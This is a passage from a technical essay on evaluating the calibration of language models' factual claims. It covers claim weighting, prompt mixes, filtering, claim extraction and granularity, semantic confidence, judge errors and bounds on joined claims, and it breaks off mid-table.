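Wüthrich shows how much the weights can matter by constructing premiums between 800 and 1,200 that are perfectly calibrated when every policy counts once. When policies are weighted by exposure, losses exceed the premium by about 42 for policies priced up to 1,000 and fall short of it by 25 for the others, so the expensive policies subsidize the cheap ones. Premiums are calibrated with either weighting if they meet a stricter condition, that the average loss equals the premium among policies that share both a premium and an exposure. The equivalent condition for claims is that, among responses of each length, claims scored z have a truth rate of z.

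Insurers have good reason to weight by exposure, because their total premiums must cover their total losses. For generated claims, the choice depends on how the text is used. A publisher who has to correct every false statement in a large body of generated text should use the pooled average, because each false claim adds work. The per-response draw fits better when someone asks a single question and relies on one claim in the answer.

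### The mix of prompts

Suppose a model's claims scored 0.8 are true 90% of the time when they are about films and 60% of the time when they are about surgery. If a test contains two such film claims for every surgery claim, the truth rate is (2 × 0.9 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8, and the scores are calibrated. If it contains one film claim for every two surgery claims, the truth rate is 0.7 and the scores are overconfident. The model is the same in both tests. (Within each topic taken alone, its scores are miscalibrated.)

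The pooled truth rate at a given score weights each topic by its number of claims with that score, rather than its number of prompts. Suppose half the prompts are about films and half about surgery, every claim has a score of 0.8, and each film answer contains twice as many claims as each surgery answer. If 90% of the claims in each film answer and 60% in each surgery answer are true, the pooled truth rate is 0.8, while the average truth rate per response is 0.75. Evaluators who balance the topics in a list of prompts may therefore still have an unbalanced set of claims.

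The same thing can happen when researchers combine benchmarks. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* covers eight datasets, with average response lengths ranging from 286 tokens on one to 2,403 on another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 398 and 4,194 tokens on these two, while ordinary instruction-tuned models averaged 205 and 1,123. If the number of claims grew in proportion to length, a pooled average over equally many prompts would give the second dataset more than ten times the weight of the first for the reasoning models, but only about five and a half times for the others. A comparison of their pooled calibration would then partly reflect the different mixes of questions.

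*Think Through Uncertainty* warns that ECE can reward a constant score set at a dataset's average accuracy. Such a score is calibrated only for a mix of claims with that average accuracy. In the film and surgery example, a constant 0.8 would have an ECE of zero on the first mix and 0.1 on the second.

An evaluator who knows each topic's truth rate at a given score can compute the rate for a new mix of topics by multiplying each topic's rate by its new share of the claims with that score and adding the results. This works only if the rates within topics stay the same. If the new surgery questions are harder than the old ones, the 60% rate no longer applies.

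Prompts can affect truth rates far more than this. Kalai and Vempala give two extremes in an appendix. In one, every prompt is already a complete document, so a model can avoid every falsehood by adding nothing. In the other, every prompt begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named...", and since no such elves exist, any names the model supplies are invented. A claim about how often a model is right, or how well its scores match that rate, is therefore relative to some distribution of prompts.

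### Repetition, abstention and filtering

Suppose an evaluator samples ten responses to one prompt. All ten contain the same true claim, and each also contains one false claim that appears in no other response. Every claim has a score of 0.5. If the evaluator counts every appearance, 10 of 20 are true and the scores are calibrated. If the evaluator counts each distinct claim once, 1 of 11 is true and the scores are badly overconfident. The first count describes what readers of the ten responses encounter, while the second describes a database of those claims with duplicates removed.

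Systems also leave claims out. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) presents a method for training models to commit only to some of the claims they consider. The method raised the factuality score of a small Llama model from 61.51 to 71.79 without giving the model any new information. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* compares its method with two simpler ones, one that deletes single claims and one that withholds the whole answer. Leaving claims out can improve the output, but it also changes the set of claims being averaged, so scores that were calibrated before may not be calibrated afterwards.

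Whether they are depends on the rule for leaving claims out. Under the pooled average, a filter that uses only a claim's own score does no harm, because it keeps either all the claims with a given score or none of them. If a filter uses other information, the truth rate among claims with score z becomes

(truth rate before filtering) × P(kept | true, score z) / P(kept | score z).

Filtering claims that have the same score changes their truth rate unless true and false claims are equally likely to pass the filter. The table shows the effect of four filters on 100 claims scored 0.8, of which 80 are true.

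| Filter | True claims kept | False claims kept | Truth rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every claim scored below 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Delete half the claims at random | 40 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Delete claims that a web search appears to contradict | 75 | 5 | 0.94 |
| Delete claims that most readers already know | 40 | 20 | 0.67 |

The web search makes the output more accurate but the scores less calibrated, because the scores do not reflect what the search found. A developer could fix this by using the search results to update the scores. Deleting common knowledge has the opposite effect, because it removes mostly safe claims and a score of 0.8 is then too high for those that remain.

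Some filters use the scores of the other claims in an answer, even though they seem to use only the claim's own score. A rule that shows the three highest-scored claims in each answer will drop a claim scored 0.8 if the others have 0.9 and keep it if they have 0.4. A rule that withholds answers with a low average score tends to keep the claim in the first case and drop it in the second. If a claim scored 0.8 is more likely to be true when the other claims have high scores, the first rule lowers the truth rate at 0.8 and the second raises it.

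Even filtering claims by their own scores can change the per-response average, because it changes N. In the earlier example of two responses with eight claims each, the second response has two claims scored 0.8 and six scored 0.3, and the per-response truth rate at 0.8 is 0.80. Deleting every claim scored below 0.5 leaves the second response with two claims, which now count for more, and the rate falls to 0.6875.

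Evaluators select claims too when they exclude those they cannot verify, which may be easier or harder than the rest.

### When scores and outcomes affect each other

Drawing prompts, responses and claims from fixed distributions assumes that earlier scores don't affect later draws. Dawid's forecaster predicts events one at a time, and there is a large literature on what he can achieve if the events depend on his forecasts.

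Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature, who picks the sequence of events. If the forecaster may not use chance, Nature can always pick a sequence that defeats his rule. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) gives an example in which an agent sees each forecast before acting and makes the event happen if and only if the forecast is below 0.5. Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5. For example, the event always follows a forecast of 0.3 and never follows a forecast of 0.7.

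Foster and Vohra prove that a forecaster who may randomize can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of outcomes. Suppose, for example, that the event has so far happened too often after forecasts of 0.49 and too rarely after forecasts of 0.51. The forecaster picks between the two at random, and the outcome cannot depend on his pick. If the event happens, his record gets worse if he picked 0.49 and better if he picked 0.51. If it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds, these effects cancel on average, apart from a small remainder due to the gap between the two numbers.

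In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) consider a Nature who sees everything the forecaster does except his random draws. Several known strategies have a calibration error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so halving the error takes four times as many forecasts. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this rate is the best possible in general.

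These strategies require no knowledge of the weather, so a long calibrated record is not enough to show that a forecaster has any. They can guarantee calibration if the agent in the example decides at the same moment as the forecaster, but not if the forecast is public first. Most claims made by language models don't have this problem, because readers can't change the facts they describe, such as the year someone was born. But customers who read a prediction that a shop will run out of flour can affect whether it does.

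Scores can more easily affect which claims come next. If users see low scores on medical answers, they may stop asking medical questions, which changes the mix of claims. Partly for this reason, Lu (2026) argues in *One Probability, Two Roles* that "the model is calibrated" is incomplete until one names a class of checks and a regime. A check is a rule for choosing which forecasts to average, such as a range of scores, a group of topics or the cases that remain after abstention. The regime specifies what stays fixed under repetition, such as a frozen version of the model or a stable stream of prompts. The paper is a preprint and carries a warning that it may contain errors.

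Lu proves a limited guarantee that explains why both are needed. Suppose that each score equals the exact probability that the claim is true, given everything that happened before. Choose a range of scores in advance. The gap between the truth rate and the mean score in that range is

Σ (T − S) / (number of claims in the range),

where the sum covers the claims in the range. Given the past, each term of the sum averages zero, so the sum grows more slowly than the number of claims and the gap shrinks to nothing. But this happens only if claims keep arriving in the range forever, and exact scores do not ensure that they will. If a model has made 40 claims with scores near 0.8 when an update stops it from using such scores, the truth rate stays wherever chance had left it after 40 claims. The overall truth rate need not settle down either. Lu constructs a learning agent that keeps switching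 between two actions with different success rates, so that its average success never converges, although every forecast is exactly right.

Lu acknowledges that the theorems are standard. An ordinary benchmark's frozen model, fixed prompts and chosen bins already provide a regime for the frequency measured on it, so that frequency needs no further assumption. Lu's requirement matters when people apply the figure to later claims, after users have changed their questions or the developer has changed the model. Naming the checks and the regime may still not be enough for long answers, because Lu's notation has one outcome per turn. If an answer contains several claims, someone also has to decide whether to count by claim or by response.

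## What counts as one claim, and when it counts as true

Pooled and per-response averages both require a list of claims, so someone has to split each paragraph a model writes into claims and decide which are true. These decisions can change the truth rate as much as the choice of weights does.

### From a response to a list of claims

Many evaluations follow a procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed in *FActScore* for grading generated biographies. They found whole responses too coarse a unit because most mix accurate and inaccurate information. Sentences were also too coarse. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 pieces of information in 7.9 sentences, or 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore used *atomic facts*, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. A language model proposed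 a list of these for each biography, people corrected the list, and other people checked every entry against English Wikipedia.

*FActScore* defines a model's score, also called FActScore, as the share of supported facts in each biography, averaged over the biographies. *OpenFActScore* (2025) instead describes it as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of facts, which is the pooled average. Two evaluations can therefore report different averages under the same name.

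A calibration test also needs a score for each claim, but an extracted claim may be a sentence that the model never wrote. *LitCab* scores the passage that each claim came from. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and then finds their passages, with a string-matching step in case it misquotes one. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the tested model gave to the tokens in the passage. GPT-4 then checks whether retrieved Wikipedia text supports the claim.

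A claim's score depends on the passage it is matched to. Suppose a ten-token passage gives someone's year of birth, and the model gave the year a probability of 0.3 and each of the other nine tokens 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.88. If the passage had 20 tokens, with the other 19 at 0.99, it would be 0.93. The extra tokens raise the claim's score without adding anything about the year. Two claims matched to the same passage get the same score, even if the model gave high probability to the tokens stating one and low probability to the tokens stating the other.

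Claims also have to make sense on their own, because the checker usually sees them without the paragraph they came from. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that goes through an answer sentence by sentence. A language model first removes content that nobody could verify, such as opinions. It then looks for ambiguity, as in "They will update the policy next year", and tries to resolve it from the question and the surrounding sentences. If readers would probably not agree on one interpretation, Claimify discards the whole sentence. Otherwise it splits the sentence into claims and puts any inferred context in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

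Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three earlier methods on long answers by Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o to run all four.

| Method | Claims in the entailment test | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |

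The longest list is almost four times as long as the shortest. About 3,000 of DnD's claims don't follow from the text, so if one of them is false, the extractor made the error, not the model under test. VeriScore produces few such claims but misses almost half of the verifiable information. If the information it misses is wrong more often than what it extracts, the truth rate measured from its claims will be too high.

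Missing context can also change a claim's truth label. Metropolitansky and Larson give an example in which John Smith's support for government regulations clashed with the host's views on a podcast about electric vehicles. The claim extracted from that sentence, "John Smith supports government regulations", is easy to understand. But a checker might find that Smith opposes regulation in health care and mark the claim false, even though his view on health care doesn't contradict the original sentence. Metropolitansky and Larson test whether adding all the missing context changes the verdict. The verdict changed for between 11.5% and 13.5% of claims with each of the four methods. Some of these changes may be due to the search engine, which can return different evidence for a longer claim.

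Checking claims separately can hide errors too. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) discusses a paragraph about Dick Hanley, a name shared by more than one person. Wikipedia supports every atomic fact in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%. But the paragraph combines facts about different people and falsely implies that they describe one man, and that implied claim is not among the atomic facts being checked.

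### Where splitting stops

Metropolitansky and Larson do not judge extraction methods by how atomic their claims are, because they see no point at which splitting is finished. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into two claims, one for each state. "California implemented a plastic bag ban" can then be split further, into "At least one state has implemented a plastic bag ban", "California has implemented a ban" and "California exists".

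The claims about California and New York are together equivalent to the original sentence. The last three claims don't together imply the claim about California, because they would all be true if California had banned fireworks and Oregon had banned plastic bags. So one might propose a stopping rule that allows a split only if the parts together are equivalent to the whole and no part follows from another.

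This rule excludes "California exists", but it doesn't provide an endpoint. The claim that California banned plastic bags is equivalent to the following pair:

- California or New York banned plastic bags.
- California banned plastic bags, or New York did not.

If both are true, California must have banned them, whatever New York did. Neither follows from the other, and each can be split again in the same way by adding Oregon. Nobody would list such claims, but only because they sound unnatural. In practice, splitting stops where the extractor's instructions and examples lead it to treat further claims as unnatural.

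Fact-checkers can tolerate this because they mainly need every error in the text to appear in some claim, and Metropolitansky and Larson cite several studies in which more atomic claims did not consistently improve fact-checking. A calibration test is more sensitive because it counts claims. "California exists" is true even if neither state banned anything, so adding it to the list raises the truth rate without changing the text. (Whether the scores remain calibrated depends on how the parts' scores relate to the score of the whole.) A truth rate for extracted claims therefore needs to be reported with the extraction method, including the model and prompt.

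### Three meanings of granularity

Splitting is only one of the things that people mean by the granularity of claims.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| How much a claim conjoins | "She was born in Leeds in 1961" | "She was born in Leeds" and "She was born in 1961" |
| How specific it is | "She was born in 1961" | "She was born in the 1960s" |
| Which wordings count as the same claim | "She was born in 1961" | "Her year of birth was 1961" |

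Splitting a conjunction into separate claims keeps all of its content. Replacing a year with a decade removes content and makes the claim more likely to be true. Rewording a claim changes neither its content nor the number of claims, but it matters when an evaluator removes duplicates or computes a score from agreement among repeated samples.

### Specificity

The method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) makes a doubtful claim less specific until it is likely enough to be true, instead of attaching a low score to it or withholding it.

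Jiang and colleagues first sample 100 answers to a question from a small Llama model and group the answers by meaning. Starting from the most common answer, they add the groups closest to it in meaning. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, they add 2019 before 2016, even if more samples gave 2016. This order makes the set easy to describe in a short phrase. GPT-4o then writes a claim that covers the answers in the set and excludes the others. For the birthplace of the performer Pepi Litman, the method moves from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine. They use held-out questions with known answers to choose a level of vagueness that keeps the error rate below a target, with a statistical guarantee for new questions of the same kind.

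Jiang and colleagues tested the method on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, on which GPT-4o gets 38.2% right. When its answers were vague enough, the small model was correct more often than GPT-4o. But the answers became steadily less informative as the share of correct ones rose. They measured informativeness by how improbable a claim was, given what the question already revealed. They had to change the grading instructions, because a grader that looks for a particular city will reject "a city in Ukraine" even if it is true.

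A vague claim can also be unclear about what it includes. Jiang and colleagues had a person read 53 of the rewritten claims and mark which of the sampled answers each one covered. Measured against the sets of answers the claims were written to describe, the person's choices had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.91, so about a fifth of the answers the person marked were not in the intended set.

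A vague system and a precise one can both be calibrated, so an evaluator comparing them must either measure informativeness separately or ask questions that fix the level of detail, such as "In which year was she born?"

### When two wordings are the same claim

A score based on agreement among samples requires a rule for deciding which samples agree. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explicitly include this rule in the definition. Their *collapsing function* B assigns each response to a question to a class, and responses in the same class count as the same answer. The *semantic confidence* for a question is the probability that the model's response falls in the most likely class. They estimate this probability from 50 samples. The model is right on that question if the most likely class also contains the correct answer.

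Suppose that, of 50 answers to a question about the capital of France, 20 read "Paris", 12 read "It's Paris", 8 read "The capital of France is Paris", 6 name Rome and 4 name Berlin. If B compares exact wordings, the most common answer is "Paris", with a confidence of 0.40. If B compares meanings, 40 answers count as Paris, which gives it a confidence of 0.80.

The model is calibrated relative to B if, for every confidence c in use,

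P(most likely class is correct | semantic confidence = c) = c.

This is truth-rate calibration with one claim per question, and it can hold for one B and fail for another. Suppose a model answers many questions about birth years, and on each question 40% of its samples give the most common year and 80% fall in the most common decade. If the most common year is right on 40% of the questions and the most common decade on 65%, the model is calibrated when B distinguishes years but overconfident when B distinguishes only decades.

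Nakkiran and colleagues also explain why a model might be calibrated in this sense after training only to predict text. Imagine multiplying the probability of every response in the most likely class by a factor e^t and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. Let A be 1 if the reference answer is in that class and 0 otherwise. The loss on that question, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability given to the reference answer, changes by

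log(1 − c + c·e^t) − t·A.

At t = 0 the slope of this expression is c − A. Averaged over all questions with confidence c, the slope is c minus the model's accuracy on them. If the model is right on 60% of the questions for which its confidence is 70%, the slope is 0.1, so making t slightly negative lowers the loss. If the accuracy equals c, no such adjustment lowers the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that this equivalence holds for every collapsing function. The argument resembles Kalai and colleagues' explanation of why pretraining should leave only a small gap at a single threshold, but it works with classes of answers and applies at every level of confidence.

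The theorem doesn't show that training finds these adjustments. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds every improvement the model could easily learn. To make this adjustment, a model has to compute how its probability is divided among the classes before it has written the answer. They prove that if the model can do this as it writes, the adjustment requires only a small addition to the model. They therefore predict that a pretrained model will be calibrated on familiar kinds of question when it can predict, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each answer, even if it can't identify the correct one.

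They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of open models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematical problems and two of factual questions. Models that had only been pretrained and that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated in nearly all cases, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. Their calibration showed no relation to their accuracy.

Two changes often broke calibration. Further training to follow instructions typically made models overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, further training with the pretraining loss preserved calibration fairly well, but training on preferences between answers damaged it. Pretrained models became underconfident when allowed to reason step by step on mathematical problems, where they cannot predict their final answer until they have worked it out. On grade-school problems, the most common answer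 was almost always correct, but often many of the samples gave a different answer.

In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen models to predict the distribution of each model's answers from the question alone. They tested three styles of answer for each model, making 15 cases. Calibration error tended to be low where the prediction was easy to learn. This supports the proposed condition, although all 15 cases used the same set of grade-school problems.

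These results also help answer Wagner and Abend's objection that generation probabilities need not match truth rates. We have reason to expect a match when pretrained models give short answers, as long as the reference text contains the right answers. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect a match on TruthfulQA, since its questions concern misconceptions that people often repeat in writing. But the favourable results don't carry over to the models most people use, because those models have had instruction training and many of them reason at length before answering.

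Semantic confidence also applies only to the most common answer. Someone who asks once for the capital of France may get "Rome", which had a 0.12 share of the samples, but the definition places no requirement on that share. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a stronger condition that covers the probabilities of all classes, but they think it is too strong to hold in general and impractical even to estimate when there are many classes.

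In practice, B is a program or another language model. For mathematical problems, Nakkiran and colleagues mostly used a program to extract the final answer and compare it. For factual questions, a Qwen model judged whether two answers meant the same, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" would fall in one class. Jiang and colleagues found that a common alternative, grouping answers that imply each other according to a smaller model, was noisy. They attribute this to its sensitivity to wording and the difficulty of defining equivalence. For example, "June 2016" implies "2016", but "2016" does not imply "June 2016". Whether they count as the same answer depends on how specific an answer the question requires.

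### Judging a text by its readers' forecasts

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, avoid dividing the text into claims. In their setup, a reader sees a text z and later has to answer a question x, for example a doctor who reads a generated clinical note and must then decide which disease the patient has. The reader's forecast f(x, z) gives a probability to each possible answer. In one version of the definition, the model is calibrated for this reader if

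P(the reader's most probable answer is correct | its forecast probability is β) = β, for every β in use.

Stronger versions of calibration apply the same requirement to every answer's probability or to the whole forecast. Calibration is meant to help with decisions. For example, a doctor whose forecasts are calibrated can correctly estimate the average loss from a policy for choosing treatments.

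Band and colleagues used this definition to train Llama 2 7B. They sampled many paragraphs on each topic and had another model merge them into one, with statements of confidence that reflected how often each claim appeared. They trained Llama on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning to reward paragraphs from which a simulated reader could make good forecasts. Readers made much better calibrated forecasts with the resulting model than with versions trained only for factuality, and their accuracy was similar or better. This held for human and simulated readers on trivia questions, and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. The model's calibration was close to GPT-4's, although its factual knowledge was far more limited.

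Under this definition, no one has to decide how many claims a paragraph contains. The question determines how specific the answer must be, and a reader can use a hedge that covers a whole paragraph as easily as one attached to a single sentence. Information that is irrelevant to every question has no weight, which is reasonable if the aim is to help with decisions.

The verdict on a text depends on the questions used to test it. Band and colleagues took trivia questions, turned each into a request for a paragraph on the topic, and tested the paragraph with the original question. If a paragraph correctly hedges its answer to that question but states nine invented claims as fact, the invented claims don't affect the result. Testing the same paragraph with questions about those nine claims could reverse the verdict.

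Whether a model counts as calibrated also depends on its readers. Suppose a model writes "I am 90% sure" before answers that are right 70% of the time. Readers who take the number at face value will make overconfident forecasts, but readers who have learned to treat it as 70% will make calibrated ones, so the model is calibrated only for the second group. It is even calibrated for someone who ignores the text and forecasts the correct base rate for every yes-or-no question. Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore prior knowledge so that forecasts would depend on the text. Real readers also use their own knowledge, which may make their forecasts better or worse calibrated.

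Band and colleagues had no questions for their test on biographies of 500 people, so they returned to evaluating claims. Claude 2 split the biographies into claims, removed subjective ones and checked the rest against Wikipedia. It also assigned the confidence scores, by copying percentages from the text and translating phrases into numbers using a study of how people interpret them. Specificity matters in such tests. A version with only the first stage of confidence training had more accurate claims than the version trained by reinforcement learning for factuality. Band and colleagues attribute this to the first version's tendency to make claims that are less precise but still objective and correct.

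### True, or supported by a source

Min and colleagues check whether a source that the users trust supports a claim, rather than whether the claim is true in general. This is easier to check, but a calibrated score of 0.8 then means that the source supports 80% of claims with that score, not that 80% of them are true. Their method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all facts are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these roughly meet these assumptions.

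Unsupported claims are often not false. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims by PerplexityAI, a system that combines a language model with web search. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For seven others, Wikipedia lacked something the researchers expected it to mention if the claim were true. Five claims were subjective, three had the wrong label, one was irrelevant and one concerned a matter on which Wikipedia contradicted itself.

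Wikipedia's silence is stronger evidence against some claims than others. If neither the article on the actress Julia Faye nor the article on the film *Cleopatra* mentions that she appeared in it, she probably didn't. But the actor Kang Ji-hwan could easily have given money to charity without Wikipedia recording it. Articles on obscure people probably leave more out. The share of ChatGPT's claims that were supported fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Most of this drop may well come from ChatGPT making more mistakes about obscure people, but some of it could reflect shorter articles.

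Some facts depend on others. If a biography invents a prize and then adds that the winner received it in Vienna, it is not clear how to label the second claim. Min and colleagues labeled facts "irrelevant" if they depended on an unsupported fact or were unrelated to the person, and counted them against the model. Of PerplexityAI's output, including the share where it declined to answer, 64.9% was supported, 11.1% unsupported and 14.8% irrelevant. Its FActScore was 71.5%, and would be about 85% if irrelevant facts were left out.

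Many claims are true only at certain times. "The unemployment rate decreased in California" has been true in some years and false in others. Metropolitansky and Larson note that Claimify can detect an ambiguous date, such as "next year", but may not detect that a date is missing. They don't recommend discarding every undated claim, because too few would remain. Present-tense claims have a related problem. If a model names the head of a company and the company replaces that person a month later, the claim is true or false depending on whether the evaluator uses the date of the response or the date of the check. A checker with an old copy of Wikipedia effectively uses the date of that copy instead.

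Vague claims have no sharp boundary between true and false. Whether an engineer is "renowned" depends on the reader's standard, and a city of 8.3 million people has "8 million" only if rounding is allowed. Evaluators can remove such claims or set a standard, or they can ask several people and use the share who agree as a graded label. People may also disagree about which sentences contain a factual claim. When Metropolitansky and Larson had three people mark such sentences, agreement among the three (Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level) was only 0.44 in the first practice round and reached 0.72 after discussion and more practice.

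A partly true claim can get a partial label, count as false or go back to the extractor for further splitting. Min and colleagues preferred splitting because annotators may disagree about partial support, and a strict standard that counts anything partly true as false gives the same score to a text with one error and a text with many. In their example, two short biographies have 66.7% and 10% of their facts supported, and a strict standard gives both zero.

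### Claims that nobody can settle

Suppose a system gives 100 claims a score of 0.8. The source supports 72 of them, refutes 8 and does not settle the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 undecidable claims | Truth rate | Verdict on a score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 72/80 = 0.90 | underconfident by 0.10 |
| Count them as false | 72/100 = 0.72 | overconfident by 0.08 |
| Count them as true | 92/100 = 0.92 | underconfident by 0.12 |

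The system is calibrated if exactly eight of the 20 claims are true. Leaving the 20 out amounts to assuming that 18 are true, the same rate as among the claims that the source settled. That could be too generous, since a claim may be hard to verify because the model made it up. Counting them all as false is reasonable if the source is nearly complete. *LitCab* counts every claim that the retrieved passages don't support as false, and Min and colleagues do the same with every fact that Wikipedia doesn't support.

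Without further evidence, the data show only that the truth rate is between 0.72 and 0.92. An evaluator can report this range, or use better sources to check a random sample of the undecidable claims. If 10 of the 20 turn out to be true, the truth rate is 0.82.

### Errors by the judge

Checking claims by hand is expensive (Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography), so a language model usually does it. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 25% of false ones. If the truth rate among claims with some score is 0.60, the judge will accept

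0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.67

of them. If their score is 0.60, they are calibrated but look underconfident. If it is 0.67, they look calibrated but are overconfident.

For any truth rate r, this judge's measured rate is 0.25 + 0.70r. A truth rate of 0.20 becomes 0.39, and a truth rate of 1 becomes 0.95. This flattens the reliability curve, making low-scored claims look much more accurate than they are and high-scored claims slightly less accurate. When r is 5/6, the false claims the judge accepts balance the true ones it rejects, so the measured rate is exactly right even though the judge mislabels one claim in twelve. A judge can therefore reproduce a model's overall accuracy and still be unreliable on single claims. Min and colleagues report that their automatic method estimates a model's FActScore with an error below 2%, but that is the error in the overall score and doesn't imply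 that 98% of the labels are right.

If the evaluator knows the judge's two acceptance rates, the error can be undone:

truth rate = (measured rate − 0.25) / 0.70.

The rates have to come from a sample of claims that people have carefully checked. Dividing by 0.70 also multiplies any chance error in the measured rate by about 1.4. Most importantly, the correction assumes that the judge is equally reliable at every score. If the judge accepts false claims more often when their scores are high, the evaluator needs separate acceptance rates for each range of scores.

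In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) show that errors in the labels can change how scoring methods rank when those errors are related to the scores. They compared eight ways of scoring answers, using four models, four sets of questions and seven measures of correctness. Some of these measures count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, some compare numerical representations of the two texts, and some use a language model as a judge. The ranking of the eight methods changed when only the measure of correctness was changed. The comparison used AUROC, which measures discrimination rather than calibration.

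They trace much of the problem to length. One common score is the probability of the whole answer, which falls with each additional token. ROUGE-L (F1), a common measure of word overlap, also favours short answers because it penalises extra words. A short answer is therefore more likely both to have a high score and to count as correct, even if length has nothing to do with truth. Answer length alone was competitive with other scoring methods when word-overlap measures determined correctness, but came last when language models judged it.

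The same effect can make miscalibrated scores look calibrated. Suppose half of a system's answers are short and have a score of 0.8, while the other half are long and have a score of 0.4. The truth rate is 0.6 in both groups, so the scores are miscalibrated and useless for finding errors. A judge accepts all true short answers and half of the false ones, but only 60% of true long answers and 10% of false ones. The measured truth rates are 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 for the short answers and 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.4 for the long ones. The scores now appear perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.71 instead of the true 0.50.

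Santilli and colleagues show that if the judge's errors are unrelated to the scores, no scoring method gains an advantage, although each method's AUROC may move towards 0.5. Such errors can still change the verdict on calibration, as they did with the judge that turned 0.60 into 0.67. A judge good enough for ranking scoring methods may therefore not be good enough for measuring their calibration.

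Santilli and colleagues also compared the measures with human judgments of 450 answers, each labelled by four people. Language-model judges matched the human labels most closely. Word-overlap measures depended heavily on the cutoff for counting an answer as correct, and the best cutoff varied by task. They recommend language-model judges, but only after checking them against human labels on each new task. They also warn against using the same model to score confidence in answers and to judge whether they are correct, because an error that makes the model assign high confidence to a false answer may also make it judge that answer correct.

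## How splitting and joining claims changes the verdict

People often need a score for a different unit from the one an evaluator tested. A doctor who has scores for single claims may want to know whether a whole sentence is right. An editor who has one score for a paragraph may want to know which claim in it to check. Calibration at one unit limits the possible truth rates at another, but often too loosely to be useful.

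### When every claim has to be true

Suppose a model writes sentences that each make two claims, both scored 0.8. Each claim is true 80% of the time, so the claims are calibrated. A sentence counts as true only if both of its claims are true, and how often that happens depends on whether the errors fall in the same sentences.

| How the errors fall | Both claims true | Exactly one true | Neither true |
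|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same sentence | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Independently | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Always in the same sentence | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |

No other pattern gives a result outside the range from 0.60 to 0.80. The first claim is wrong in 20% of sentences and so is the second, so together they can spoil at most 40% of sentences and must spoil at least 20%. For n claims with truth rates p₁ to pₙ, the same reasoning gives what statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

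max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − p_i)) ≤ P(all n claims true) ≤ the smallest p_i.

If a sentence joins two claims, each scored 0.8, the product of the scores, 0.64, is the right score for the sentence when the errors are independent. The minimum, 0.8, is the highest the right score can be, and it is right only if the more likely claim is true whenever the less likely one is. The mean is also 0.8 here, and it is right only if the two claims are always true or false together. When the scores differ, the mean is too high whatever the pattern of errors. For example, calibrated claims scored 0.9 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.7, but the sentence can be true at most half the time.

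The range widens as claims are added. Ten claims scored 0.95 are all true between 50% and 95% of the time, and the product is about 0.60. With 25 such claims the lower bound is zero, the product is 0.28 and the upper bound is still 0.95. So a reader who knows only that a model's claims are calibrated at 0.95 can't tell whether nearly all of its 25-claim responses are free of errors or none of them are. (The product can be right without independence if each score is the chance that a claim is true given that the earlier ones are.)

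Even these bounds assume that claims scored 0.8 are true 80% of the time in the sentences being joined, which pooled calibration does not guarantee. Suppose half of all claims scored 0.8 stand alone and are true 90% of the time, while the other half come in pairs and are true 70% of the time. The pooled truth rate is 80%, but both claims in a pair are true only between 40% and 70% of the time.

### Whether errors come together

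Comparing the accuracy of claims and sentences in the same responses gives some idea of how errors are distributed. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write 500 biographies each. They used a program to split each biography into sentences and a language model to split it into claims, about five per sentence. They then checked each sentence and claim against the person's Wikipedia article. The last column of the table shows what sentence accuracy would be if every sentence contained exactly five claims and all errors were independent.

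| Model | Share of claims correct | Share of sentences correct | Claim share to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.723 | 0.462 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.733 | 0.455 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.647 | 0.347 | 0.11 |
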